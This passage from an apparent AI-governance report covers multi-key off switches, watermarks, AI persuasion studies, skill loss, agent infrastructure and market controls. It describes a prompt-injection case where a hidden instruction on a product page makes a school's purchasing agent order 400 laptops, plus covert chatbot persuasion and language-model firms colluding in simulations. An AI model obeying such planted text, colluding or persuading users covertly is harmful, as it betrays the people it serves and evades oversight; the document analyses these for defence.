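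The agents' emergency powers have the same weakness. Four offices each decide whether to approve one power, so there are 16 possible combinations, including none. No power is dangerous alone, but two of the six pairs are, and so is every combination of three or four. So 7 of the 16 combinations are dangerous, and no office would see the danger by looking only at the power it had approved.

Sahoo and Shenk worked this out by hand for one invented system and ran no experiment, so their numbers don't measure how often such failures happen. Their argument still matters for power concentration, because an elected government could lose control through the chokepoints it had set up to govern AI, while the agents remained entirely under the control of a cloud company or a faction in the army.

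### Limits on what an inspector learns and controls

Sastry and colleagues suggest five guardrails:

- leave out small-scale AI computing and computing that has nothing to do with AI;
- use methods that protect privacy;
- restrict computing in advance only for risks that justify doing so;
- review from time to time which technologies need controls;
- give every control legal and procedural safeguards.

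Some of the tools described in earlier chapters already limit what an inspector learns. A zero-knowledge proof can confirm which model gave an answer without revealing the model, and a coil around a power cable doesn't reveal the contents of anyone's documents. Davidson and colleagues also mention that an auditor could question an AI system that can read a company's confidential data but can't leak it. The newspaper's searches would stay private if the inspector learned only that they weren't a large training run.

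However, these privacy methods hide who is using the strongest models and for what, which somebody has to know to detect a plot. One way to reduce this conflict is to give people less privacy the more power they have. A small customer's requests could stay secret, while several independent overseers read the log of what executives and ministers do with unreleased models.

Limiting what an inspector controls is a separate problem. Sastry and colleagues discuss multiparty control, in which a risky training run needs the consent of several parties. The same idea could apply to an off switch that needs several keys. Suppose each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others:

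| Keys needed | Chance that dishonest holders can force a wrongful stop | Chance that they can block a justified stop |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 10% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys to order a stop protects against both wrongful stops and the blocking of justified ones. Requiring all five almost rules out a wrongful stop, but lets any one keyholder block a justified one.

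The agents in Sahoo and Shenk's data centre need similar limits. An agent that created the conditions for a restart shouldn't also be able to request it. A stop order should cover copies of the workload and stay in force if part of the system fails. These limits would prevent some legitimate restarts. The government would also need at least one way of stopping the workload that the agents couldn't block or alter. A backup switch that relied on the same identity system as the agents wouldn't count, because whoever controlled that system could disable the switch.

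The same goes for people. If one president could dismiss three of the five keyholders, those three keys would in effect be one, and the chance of abuse would return to 10 per cent.

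## Epistemic erosion and tests of content and persuasion

A company that controls a popular chatbot could use it to influence what millions of people believe. But people could also become worse at forming sound beliefs without anyone intending it. Epistemic erosion has four parts: false content or content of unknown origin, large-scale persuasion, increasing similarity in what people think and write, and loss of the habit of judging for oneself. Engineers can trace some content to its source, and auditors can test how persuasive a model is. The last two parts are harder to test, because the evidence is in what many people write and in what they can still do after the conversation ends.

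### Marks that show where content came from

A signed provenance record travels with a file and lists who or what made it and how it has changed since. The camera or editing program calculates a short fingerprint of the file, then signs both the fingerprint and the record with a secret key. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check the signature, and if even one pixel has changed since the signing, the fingerprint no longer matches the file. A valid signature proves that the key's holder vouched for this exact file, but the picture can still be misleading, because somebody can stage a scene and photograph it with a camera that signs its pictures.

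A statistical watermark is part of the content itself. Language models write one token at a time. In a simple scheme, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, differently at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. About 50 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text are favoured ones, while marked text might contain 60 per cent. Someone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In a text of 200 tokens, ordinary writing would contain 120 or more favoured tokens by chance about 3 times in 1,000. In a text of 1,000 tokens, it would practically never contain 600.

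A watermark shows that a text probably came from a particular generator, but short texts give weak evidence. If somebody rewrites half of a 200-token text, the share of favoured tokens falls to about 55 per cent, which unmarked text reaches about 9 per cent of the time. Even the stricter test would wrongly flag about 3,000 of a million human-written posts.

Provenance records are easier to remove than watermarks, since a screenshot creates a new file without the record. Both methods also fail if nobody adds the mark. A person can run an openly released model on a private computer with the watermark switched off, or write a false story by hand, so the absence of a mark doesn't show whether content is genuine. Marks are more useful to people who want to show that their own content is genuine, such as a newspaper whose photograph a politician has called a fake.

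Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that new systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, and those already on the market had until 2 December. A voluntary code sets out practical steps for complying, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Uuk (2026) reports in *The Watermarking Era* that Anthropic has published its plans for marking Claude's text, and that experts have rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

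People who publish deepfakes must also label them visibly. AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs a visible label too, but only if it has had no human review or editorial control, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’* (2026). Most readers will see no label on anything else. Ball complains that a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark, because most people can't access a detector.

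For companies that comply, these duties come close to meeting all four conditions of the test of reach. Software can detect the mark and trace it to a generator, the law sets a standard, and regulators can fine companies that ignore it. But the standard is based on where content came from, so it covers AI summaries even when they are accurate and doesn't cover false articles that people write by hand.

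Knowing the origin may not change much either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared ordinary search placement with persuasion by chatbots in two randomised studies with a total of 2,012 participants. The chatbots could steer people towards sponsored products, mostly without their noticing. Labelling the products "Sponsored" didn't make people recognise the chatbot's arguments as persuasion. Explanations may work better than labels. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), short warnings cut AI's persuasive effect by 48 per cent in two experiments with 3,208 people.

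### Experiments on persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of AI persuasion, with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Each participant discussed one of 707 political positions with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained in the conversations the study followed up.

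The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. An instruction to use facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than a simple instruction to persuade, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The facts were often wrong, though, and the most persuasive setups were less accurate:

| | Average setup | Most persuasive setup |
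|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

That is roughly one false claim per conversation in the average setup and between six and seven in the most persuasive one. The false claims may not be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. A developer that trains a model to be persuasive could therefore make it less truthful by accident.

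Compute accounting is a poor guide to this danger. Ten times as much training compute added an estimated 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A small Llama model became at least as persuasive as the less persuasive of those two versions when a scoring program based on GPT-4o picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The Llama model took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

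A follow-up study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with elite competitive debaters, who chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its advantage over debaters who had also been coached disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed. A regulator could easily check such limits, but they would make a chatbot less useful for almost everything else.

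People in these conversations were largely unable to tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied. After five to ten months, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

### What a test before release could miss

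These experiments resemble the test a developer might run before releasing a model, and signatories to the EU Code could use them for the assessment of harmful manipulation it requires. But the researchers paid people to talk about politics with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. To find out what happens in ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

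For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, which would correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in a yes-or-no vote.

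The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in only 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the first group, and 40 per cent of that group never encountered the topic. A test that measured only the open conversation would have overestimated the effect of this hidden campaign about tenfold. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

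But a small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. If 10 million voters used such a chatbot, a shift of one percentage point would be 100,000 votes. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change in votes, and effects this small are hard to test for. At the precision Velez and colleagues achieved, a test would need roughly 5,600 people for eight weeks to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. For an effect half that size, it would need more than 22,000.

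A larger experiment could still miss effects that spread from person to person. If the philosophy student from the first chapter is in the group with AI and classmates in the control group pick up her arguments, both groups change and the difference between them shrinks. Researchers could avoid this by comparing whole schools or towns, or a developer could release a model in some regions first and compare them with regions that don't have it yet. Either would take longer than a laboratory test, and a developer racing its competitors would have little reason to wait.

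Testers also have to measure the right outcome. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but the effects on attitudes didn't predict the effects on actions. A model that passed a test of attitude change could still be good at getting people to act.

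A deliberate campaign is easier to find in the chatbot's replies than in its users' opinions. In the basic income experiment, 100 randomly chosen conversations from the first group would have had a 97 per cent chance of including at least one in which the chatbot raised the subject (1 − 0.966^100 ≈ 0.97). An auditor would also need to know how often the unmodified chatbot raised it. If users don't want auditors to read their conversations, an auditor could instead send the chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers.

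Such checks have to continue after release, because a company can change a chatbot's instructions at any time. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users could hardly miss that, but an unplanned, consistent slant that was there from the start would be much harder to recognise as a fault.

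### Sameness of expression and opinion

AI can improve each person's writing while making everyone's writing more alike. In a hypothetical class, 100 students write about compulsory voting. Without AI, they divide evenly among five main arguments, so two students chosen at random make the same argument 20 per cent of the time. With AI, 60 students use one argument and 10 use each of the others, so two students chosen at random match 40 per cent of the time. Every essay may be better than before, and an auditor who read only one of them would find nothing wrong.

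*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises several experiments that found this pattern, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from AI improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. It also cites an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, which found that AI kept the core content of a text but made style more uniform and less complex. Uniform style is a smaller worry than uniform opinion, but co-writing with AI also made argumentative essays less diverse in an experiment by Padmakumar and He.

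More competition between AI companies might not keep writing varied. According to research reviewed in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), writing tends to converge even when people use models from different companies. Better design might help. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI improved student essays but made their structure more alike, and that giving the same model different instructions could reverse the convergence. A developer could therefore test several default settings and choose one that preserves variety.

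Auditors couldn't yet hold a developer to a limit, partly because the measurements are unreliable. A common method converts each text into a list of numbers and calculates how closely the lists align. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that this score depends first on the texts' length. If AI makes people's essays longer or shorter, the score could change even when their ideas don't.

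Even with better measurements, someone would still have to decide how much sameness is too much. If 60 students chose the same argument because it was the strongest, the teacher might be pleased, and doctors should mostly agree about vaccines. Anyone setting a limit would have to distinguish people who agree because they have weighed the same evidence from people who agree because they asked the same chatbot, even though the two groups' essays might look identical.

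### Loss of independent judgement

To test whether people lose a skill when they use AI, researchers can take the AI away and see how they perform alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. In the first, one group could ask GPT-5 for help with 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The AI group got 57 per cent right, compared with 74 per cent in the control group. They also skipped 20 per cent of the problems, compared with 11 per cent in the control group, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

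The comparison wasn't entirely fair. The researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve basic fractions, but in the AI group such people could get through by copying answers. The second experiment tested everyone's ability before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people also did worse once they lost the AI.

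Suppose a regulator used this as an audit, and required people who had used an assistant to score at least 90 per cent as well afterwards as people who hadn't:

| Group | Correct answers without AI | Share of the control group's score |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, everyone with AI | 57% | 77% |
| Second experiment, everyone with AI | 71% | 92% |
| Second experiment, people who asked for answers | 65% | 84% |
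| Second experiment, people who asked for hints | 76% | 99% |

GPT-5 would fail in the first experiment and pass in the second, though the tasks were nearly the same. The result also seems to depend on what people ask for, which a developer only partly controls. People chose whether to ask for hints or answers, so other differences between them may explain some of the gap. A developer could make hints the default, and in an earlier trial that Liu and colleagues cite, a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor did less harm to students' later performance. But many users would switch to a chatbot that gave them the answer.

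The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so they don't show that anyone lost a skill permanently. Solving fractions is also very different from judging whether a news story is true. A regulator would have to decide which skills people need to keep, since few people mind losing some of them, such as long division. Some losses might take years to appear, and by then it could be hard to find a control group that hadn't used AI.

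Researchers are beginning to run longer studies that look at habits. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. According to its full title, AI support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. The chapter on measuring delegation covers a study of disempowering conversations with Claude.

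Auditors can't rely on asking users whether AI has helped them. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites surveys in which about half of students thought chatbots improved their learning, and warns that such beliefs may be wrong. It also cites a 2025 study of experienced programmers who believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI coding tools are much better now, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to measure performance directly.

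### Experiments in which AI corrected false beliefs

AI can also leave people better informed, even about beliefs that psychologists had thought were almost impossible to change. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had an AI model argue against it. In the second of two experiments, people's confidence in the theory fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, and almost a quarter of those who had leaned towards believing it ended up leaning against it. Confidence fell by only 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

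The first experiment, which had 1,290 participants, tested why the conversations reduced belief. Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard conversation and by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the effect, and neither did instructing the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI worked mainly by supplying relevant evidence, and that people might do as well if they had the same evidence.

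A limit on persuasiveness would therefore be a bad standard, because it can't separate good persuasion from bad. If a regulator banned chatbots that moved opinions by more than 10 points, the ban would cover the one that corrected conspiracy theories but not the average political persuader, which moved people by 9.4, though the scales aren't strictly comparable. The same abilities can also spread false beliefs. Research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories.

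Accuracy would be a better thing to regulate. An auditor could instruct a model to persuade people on many subjects, then check its claims. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78 per cent of claims were accurate under most instructions, but only 62 per cent were when it was told to use information. It would have broken a rule that accuracy mustn't fall by more than five points. Automated checks agreed fairly well with professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). A model could still mislead people by stating only the true facts that suited its side, and somebody would have to settle disputes about what is true.

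Even an accurate chatbot might leave people unable to judge for themselves. Conversations with AI reduced belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at recognising it, according to the title of a paper by Rani and colleagues (2026, cited in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, 2026). A chatbot that people had to consult every time would do well on a standard that counted only corrected beliefs. A fuller test would have the same people return a month later and judge, without help, false claims they hadn't seen before.

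## Agent infrastructure: tracing what AI agents do

When an AI agent buys something, cancels a contract or sells shares, it leaves a record. This makes its actions easier to follow than a chatbot's effect on what people believe. The record can often be traced to a person, and the action can sometimes be reversed. Agent infrastructure would make both easier. Chan and colleagues divide it into tools for attribution, interaction and response.

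### Attribution, interaction and response

Attribution starts with an identifier for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can work for different people and behave differently. If an agent splits a job among helper agents, the identifier can link them all to the original. Identity binding then links the agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private until somebody has a legal reason to ask for it.

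A certificate adds claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval. Its value depends on who issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that TRUSTe-certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without the certificate.

Agent infrastructure can shape what agents do. An oversight layer monitors an agent and refers doubtful steps to a person or a trusted automated system, though people who get too many alerts may start to ignore them. A commitment device makes a promise enforceable, as when an escrow service holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive. Websites could also give agents a separate channel, which the operator could close without disrupting human visitors if malicious instructions began to spread from agent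 to agent.

People or other agents could file incident reports, which are especially useful for agents running on private computers, where no provider monitors them. Rollback cancels or reverses an action, as banks already do with fraudulent payments, but nobody can reverse an injury caused by a robot. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, agent infrastructure is less mature at detecting and remedying harm.

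### A wrongful order, from purchase to refund

Suppose a school asks its purchasing agent to buy 40 laptops for no more than €500 each on an online marketplace. A seller has hidden an instruction in a product page that tells agents to order ten times the number requested. The agent reads the page and orders 400 laptops for €200,000.

The agent's certificate limits it to spending €25,000 on its own, so the oversight layer sends the order to the school's bursar. She has already had thirty alerts that day and approves it without reading it. The marketplace holds the money in escrow until the laptops arrive.

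The next morning, the school's accounting agent compares the order with the budget and files an incident report that includes the purchasing agent's identifier. The marketplace uses the identifier to find a log of what the agent read and did, which leads to the hidden instruction. The marketplace knows whom to hold responsible because it verified the seller's legal identity before allowing it to trade. An independent examiner confirms that somebody hijacked the school's agent, which allows the school to cancel the order under the marketplace's rules. The marketplace returns the €200,000 and suspends the seller.

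This case meets all four conditions of the test of reach. There is an order to observe, a company to attribute it to, a rule that the company broke, and a marketplace that can respond. Much the same would be true of an accident. If the agent had added a zero by mistake, the log would show that too, but identifiers don't settle who is liable, so somebody would still have to decide whether the school or the agent's supplier should pay the seller's costs.

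Now suppose a thousand schools use similar agents, and all the agents choose the largest supplier because it is slightly cheaper and its website is easier for them to use. Within three years, most local suppliers have closed. Every order was correct, so there is nothing to report or reverse. The change might show up in statistics drawn from many agents' logs, but not in any single log.

### Binding promises between competitors

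Commitment devices can have a wider effect than a single order because they can change what several competitors do at once. Chan and colleagues suggest that future agents running AI companies could promise not to build systems above certain capability levels without enough safeguards, if others promised the same.

The earlier example of two developers shows how this could reduce racing. In that example, a developer always gained one point more by skipping testing than by doing it. Suppose each developer deposits 2 points with an escrow service and loses the deposit if caught skipping testing. If the service catches 90 per cent of skipped tests, a developer that skips testing loses 1.8 points on average, more than the one point it gains. Both developers then do better by testing, even without a fine set by politicians.

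But the escrow service needs a way to verify that a developer ran the tests. Chan and colleagues point out that contracts enforced by software need a reliable digital source of facts about the outside world. If the service detected only 40 per cent of skipped tests, the deposit would have to be more than 2.5. A developer that expected to win the race might also refuse to pay a deposit, and nobody could force it to join.

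Sellers could use the same device to hold each other to a high price. Better cooperation between agents can harm everyone outside the group, so a market that lets agents make binding promises also needs rules about which promises they may make.

### Limits on whole markets

Two papers from Google DeepMind propose such rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another too fast for people to supervise, and warn that a crash among agents could spread to the rest of the economy. One remedy is to partly separate the ag
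economy from the human one, for instance by giving agents their own currency and controlling its exchange for ordinary money. But the degree of separation depends on everyone's choices, and no single actor controls it. The remedy therefore has a structural problem too, because a company that kept its agents separate might lose business to one that didn't.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest more specific limits:

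- circuit breakers that slow down particular agents when activity looks abnormal, or in an emergency pause everything non-essential;
- small taxes on dealings between agents, which would discourage floods of requests;
- deposits that an agent forfeits if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently;
- a ban on agents that nobody has tied to a legal owner.

They expect agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they want some triggers to change and remain secret. They also see a risk of racing within the market. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careful agents could lose customers to careless ones unless buyers will pay extra for a certified agent. Whoever runs the register and the circuit breakers also gains power over everyone in the market, a danger covered in the chapter on power concentration.

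### Experiments with market controls

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforced rules can stop AI agents from colluding. In its simulated market, two firms run by language models sold the same two products. With no rules against collusion, the firms often divided the market, each concentrating on one product. Collusion was severe in half of 90 runs. A written ban in the models' instructions made little difference. Collusion was strong or severe in 69 per cent of runs with the ban and 71 per cent without it.

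The researchers then added a program that monitored how much each firm produced. It issued warnings, imposed fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profits, and could suspend a firm. Severe collusion fell to 5.6 per cent of runs, and strong or severe collusion to 24 per cent. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the program punished some of the patterns the researchers used to measure collusion. Firms could have learned to avoid those patterns without offering customers a better deal.

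It is also hard to tell collusion from incompetence. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models settle into normal competition less reliably than markets of people, so a strange market outcome needn't mean the agents were cooperating. Instead of colluding, the AI sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) undercut one another until they were selling below cost. The paper's remedy was to train the agents differently, which would help only if their developers agreed to do it.

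A crash is easier to recognise. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) showed three language models an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating a company whose shares they held. Two models sold every time and the third sold 77 per cent of the time, nearly always the entire holding. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that decided as these models had. With 100 agents based on one of the models, the fake headline caused a price fall of at least 5 per cent in 2 per cent of runs. With 200 agents, it did so in 92 per cent of runs.

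An investigator who could use identifiers to trace every agent to its owner would find 200 owners whose agents had each made a lawful sale. The crash happened because the agents all sold within about four minutes.

One control that worked well froze new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually fast, without waiting for any model to respond. With 400 agents, it cut the average deepest fall after the headline from about 9.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The pause that American exchanges use for large stocks didn't start in any of 300 runs, because it compares the price with a five-minute average, and the average was falling too.

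When agents automatically sold after losing 3 per cent, 400 out of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. Making agents stop trading after a 3 per cent loss was much safer, even though selling sounds prudent for each investor.

Even in an hour without any shock, the freeze halted agents based on one model 0.6 times on average and agents based on another 2.4 times. Wang and Saxena simulated only one thinly traded asset, so a real exchange would need different settings.

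Their result shows that the test of reach is too strict in one respect. A trading freeze applies to everybody, so the exchange doesn't have to attribute the fall in prices to anyone. A limit on a total can therefore constrain a harm that many people contributed to, but it needs a measurable total, a threshold, and a way to stop, all of which an exchange has. When institutions gradually hand decisions to AI, there is no sudden price fall to trigger a freeze, and a housing office can't suspend its agents for a month if nobody else can do the work.

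### What developers have deployed and disclosed

People already use AI agents to trade. The American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. They also cite a survey in which 72 per cent of American banks lacked off switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. None of the 15 academic trading-agent designs they reviewed described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model.

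Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked at 30 prominent agents of all kinds, using information available at the end of 2025:

| What the public information shows | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Supports the Model Context Protocol for connecting to other software | 20 |
| Has a documented way to pause or stop it | 20 |
| Publishes stable technical details by which websites can recognise it | 7 |
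| Supports the Agent2Agent protocol for communicating with other agents | 6 |
| Signs its web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Has no documented practice of disclosing by default that it is an AI | 21 |
| Has no published results from internal safety tests | 25 |

Developers have made agents much better at connecting to other systems than at identifying themselves. Six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon threatened the AI company Perplexity with legal action because its Comet agent didn't identify itself. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests.

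Chan and colleagues offer a likely explanation. No developer gains much by being the first to adopt identifiers, because an identifier is useful only if others recognise it, whereas a stop button is useful even if only one company has it. Staufer and colleagues may also have missed practices that developers don't disclose, because they relied on public information and got substantive comments on only four of the agents.

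A website may be able to trace an agent that doesn't identify itself. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting distinctive words or ideas in material the agent reads, so that the company providing the agent can search for them and find the owner. Detection was nearly perfect when nobody was trying to evade it, and a subtler version still worked after paraphrasing. The method only works if the provider is willing to search, so it wouldn't help with an agent somebody runs at home.

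Nearly all the agents in the index also depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A register could list thousands of agents with different names and owners, and many of them might still react to a headline in the same way.

### Does safer delegation lead to more of it?

Chan and colleagues list wider use of agents as a benefit of agent infrastructure, because the infrastructure would reassure businesses that now find agents unreliable or hard to supervise. Like the audit that cleared the city's housing system, the infrastructure could therefore speed up the transfer of decisions to AI.

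Suppose one in 200 of the school's laptop orders goes wrong and costs it €2,000, an average loss of €10 per order. If a member of staff can catch these errors with €6 worth of time per order, checking is worthwhile. If the marketplace then introduces refunds that recover 90 per cent of the loss, the average falls to €1 per order, and the school saves money by no longer checking. A few years after it stops, it may have nobody who knows how to buy laptops.

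Economists call this moral hazard. Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollback could give developers and users less reason to supervise agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar danger for the whole economy. If common standards make it almost effortless to replace human work with agents, "hyper-adoption" could outpace the safety infrastructure.

Better results for each user can also hide a loss of collective influence. Gamba and colleagues found that, in the history of email, spam filters greatly improved people's inboxes while the organised ability to challenge how the filters worked collapsed.

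Any later limit on delegation will depend on traceability. A legislature might one day cap what agents may spend without human approval, or require a person to decide who gets social housing. To enforce either rule, officials would need to be able to tell an agent's actions from a person's and find out who was responsible for the agent. With a register of agents, a government could go further and ban dealings with unregistered ones, an option that Tomašev and colleagues discuss in *Virtual Agent Economies*.

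Traceability would also be hard to add later. The protocol that directs traffic between internet networks lets any network claim to know a route to any other, which is how a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within Pakistan in 2008 accidentally took it offline worldwide. A more secure version exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it because everyone already depends on the old one.

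This reply is convincing for identifiers and logs, which any limit would need. It is weaker for rollback, which makes careless delegation cheaper but doesn't help anyone enforce a limit. Chan and colleagues suggest making users bear part of the cost, as insurers do. If the school had to pay the first €1,500 of each €2,000 loss, its average loss would be €7.50 per order, so paying €6 to check an order would be worthwhile again.

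That would work only while agents made enough mistakes. If one order in 1,000 went wrong, the average loss per order would be €2 even without refunds, so the school would stop checking. After that, only a rule would keep a person involved, and somebody would have to want that rule even though the agents were doing the job well.

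## Measuring how many decisions pass to AI

A rule that keeps people involved in decisions is hard to write or enforce without knowing who makes those decisions now. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence by delegating to AI, and they propose metrics for the economy, culture and politics. Most of these metrics don't exist yet, though some have rough substitutes.

### Proposed measures and existing figures

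| Proposed measure | Closest thing available today | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Labour's share of GDP | How much of the rest AI earned |
| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Share of firms that use AI | What the firms let it decide |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | Counts of agent accounts at single companies, such as Robinhood | How much the agents spend without approval |
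| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | Watermarks on some AI output | Unmarked content, and how many people saw it |
| Complexity of legislation | Length and readability of published laws | Whether legislators understood what they passed |

Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a large and lasting fall would be a warning sign. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to report AI's share separately from both labour and capital, which is hard because the result depends on how they measure AI's contribution. Suppose a lawyer charges €1,000 for a contract that used to take her five hours. With AI she finishes it in one, and the AI costs her €20. AI contributed 2 per cent of the contract's value if we count what she paid for it, but 80 per cent if we count the hours it saved.

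Figures on AI use are even less useful for measuring who decides. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), technology executive Tony Bader cites OECD data showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 per cent in 2023 to 20.2 per cent in 2025. A firm that uses AI to tidy up its emails counts the same as an insurer that lets AI settle claims. Bader also explains that decisions "made mainly by AI" are hard to count because a banker's signature on a loan shows who is accountable for it, but an AI system may already have ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default.

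The best public data on delegation come from AI companies, which can see how people use their products. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, tracks whether people in different places and occupations collaborate with its model Claude or delegate to it. It covers only one company's customers, so it can't show what share of a country's decisions has passed to AI.

### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

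*Who's in Charge?*, which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, is the first large study of how conversations with AI might disempower individuals. Its researchers used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of distortion, which they illustrate with somebody deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

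- reality distortion, as when the AI leads her to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland;
- value judgement distortion, as when she adopts the AI's view of whether nature or economic growth matters more;
- action distortion, as when the AI writes her public comment and it doesn't reflect what she thinks.

The classifiers rated each conversation's potential for harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Each of the other two severe ratings appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

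Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health or society, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the severe cases, people asked what to text a romantic partner, sent the AI's reply word for word and came back for the next message.

These figures measure potential because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next or what she really values. The researchers found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018 per cent. They consider these lower bounds, since someone who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to say so. The classifiers were also imprecise. More than 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level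 scale.

The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

The rise isn't good evidence that Claude became more disempowering, because who leaves ratings, or why, may have changed. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowering potential and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, the same 40 conversations make up 5.7 per cent of the total instead of 4 per cent. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it took several months, and users may also have become more willing to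 discuss personal problems. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects.

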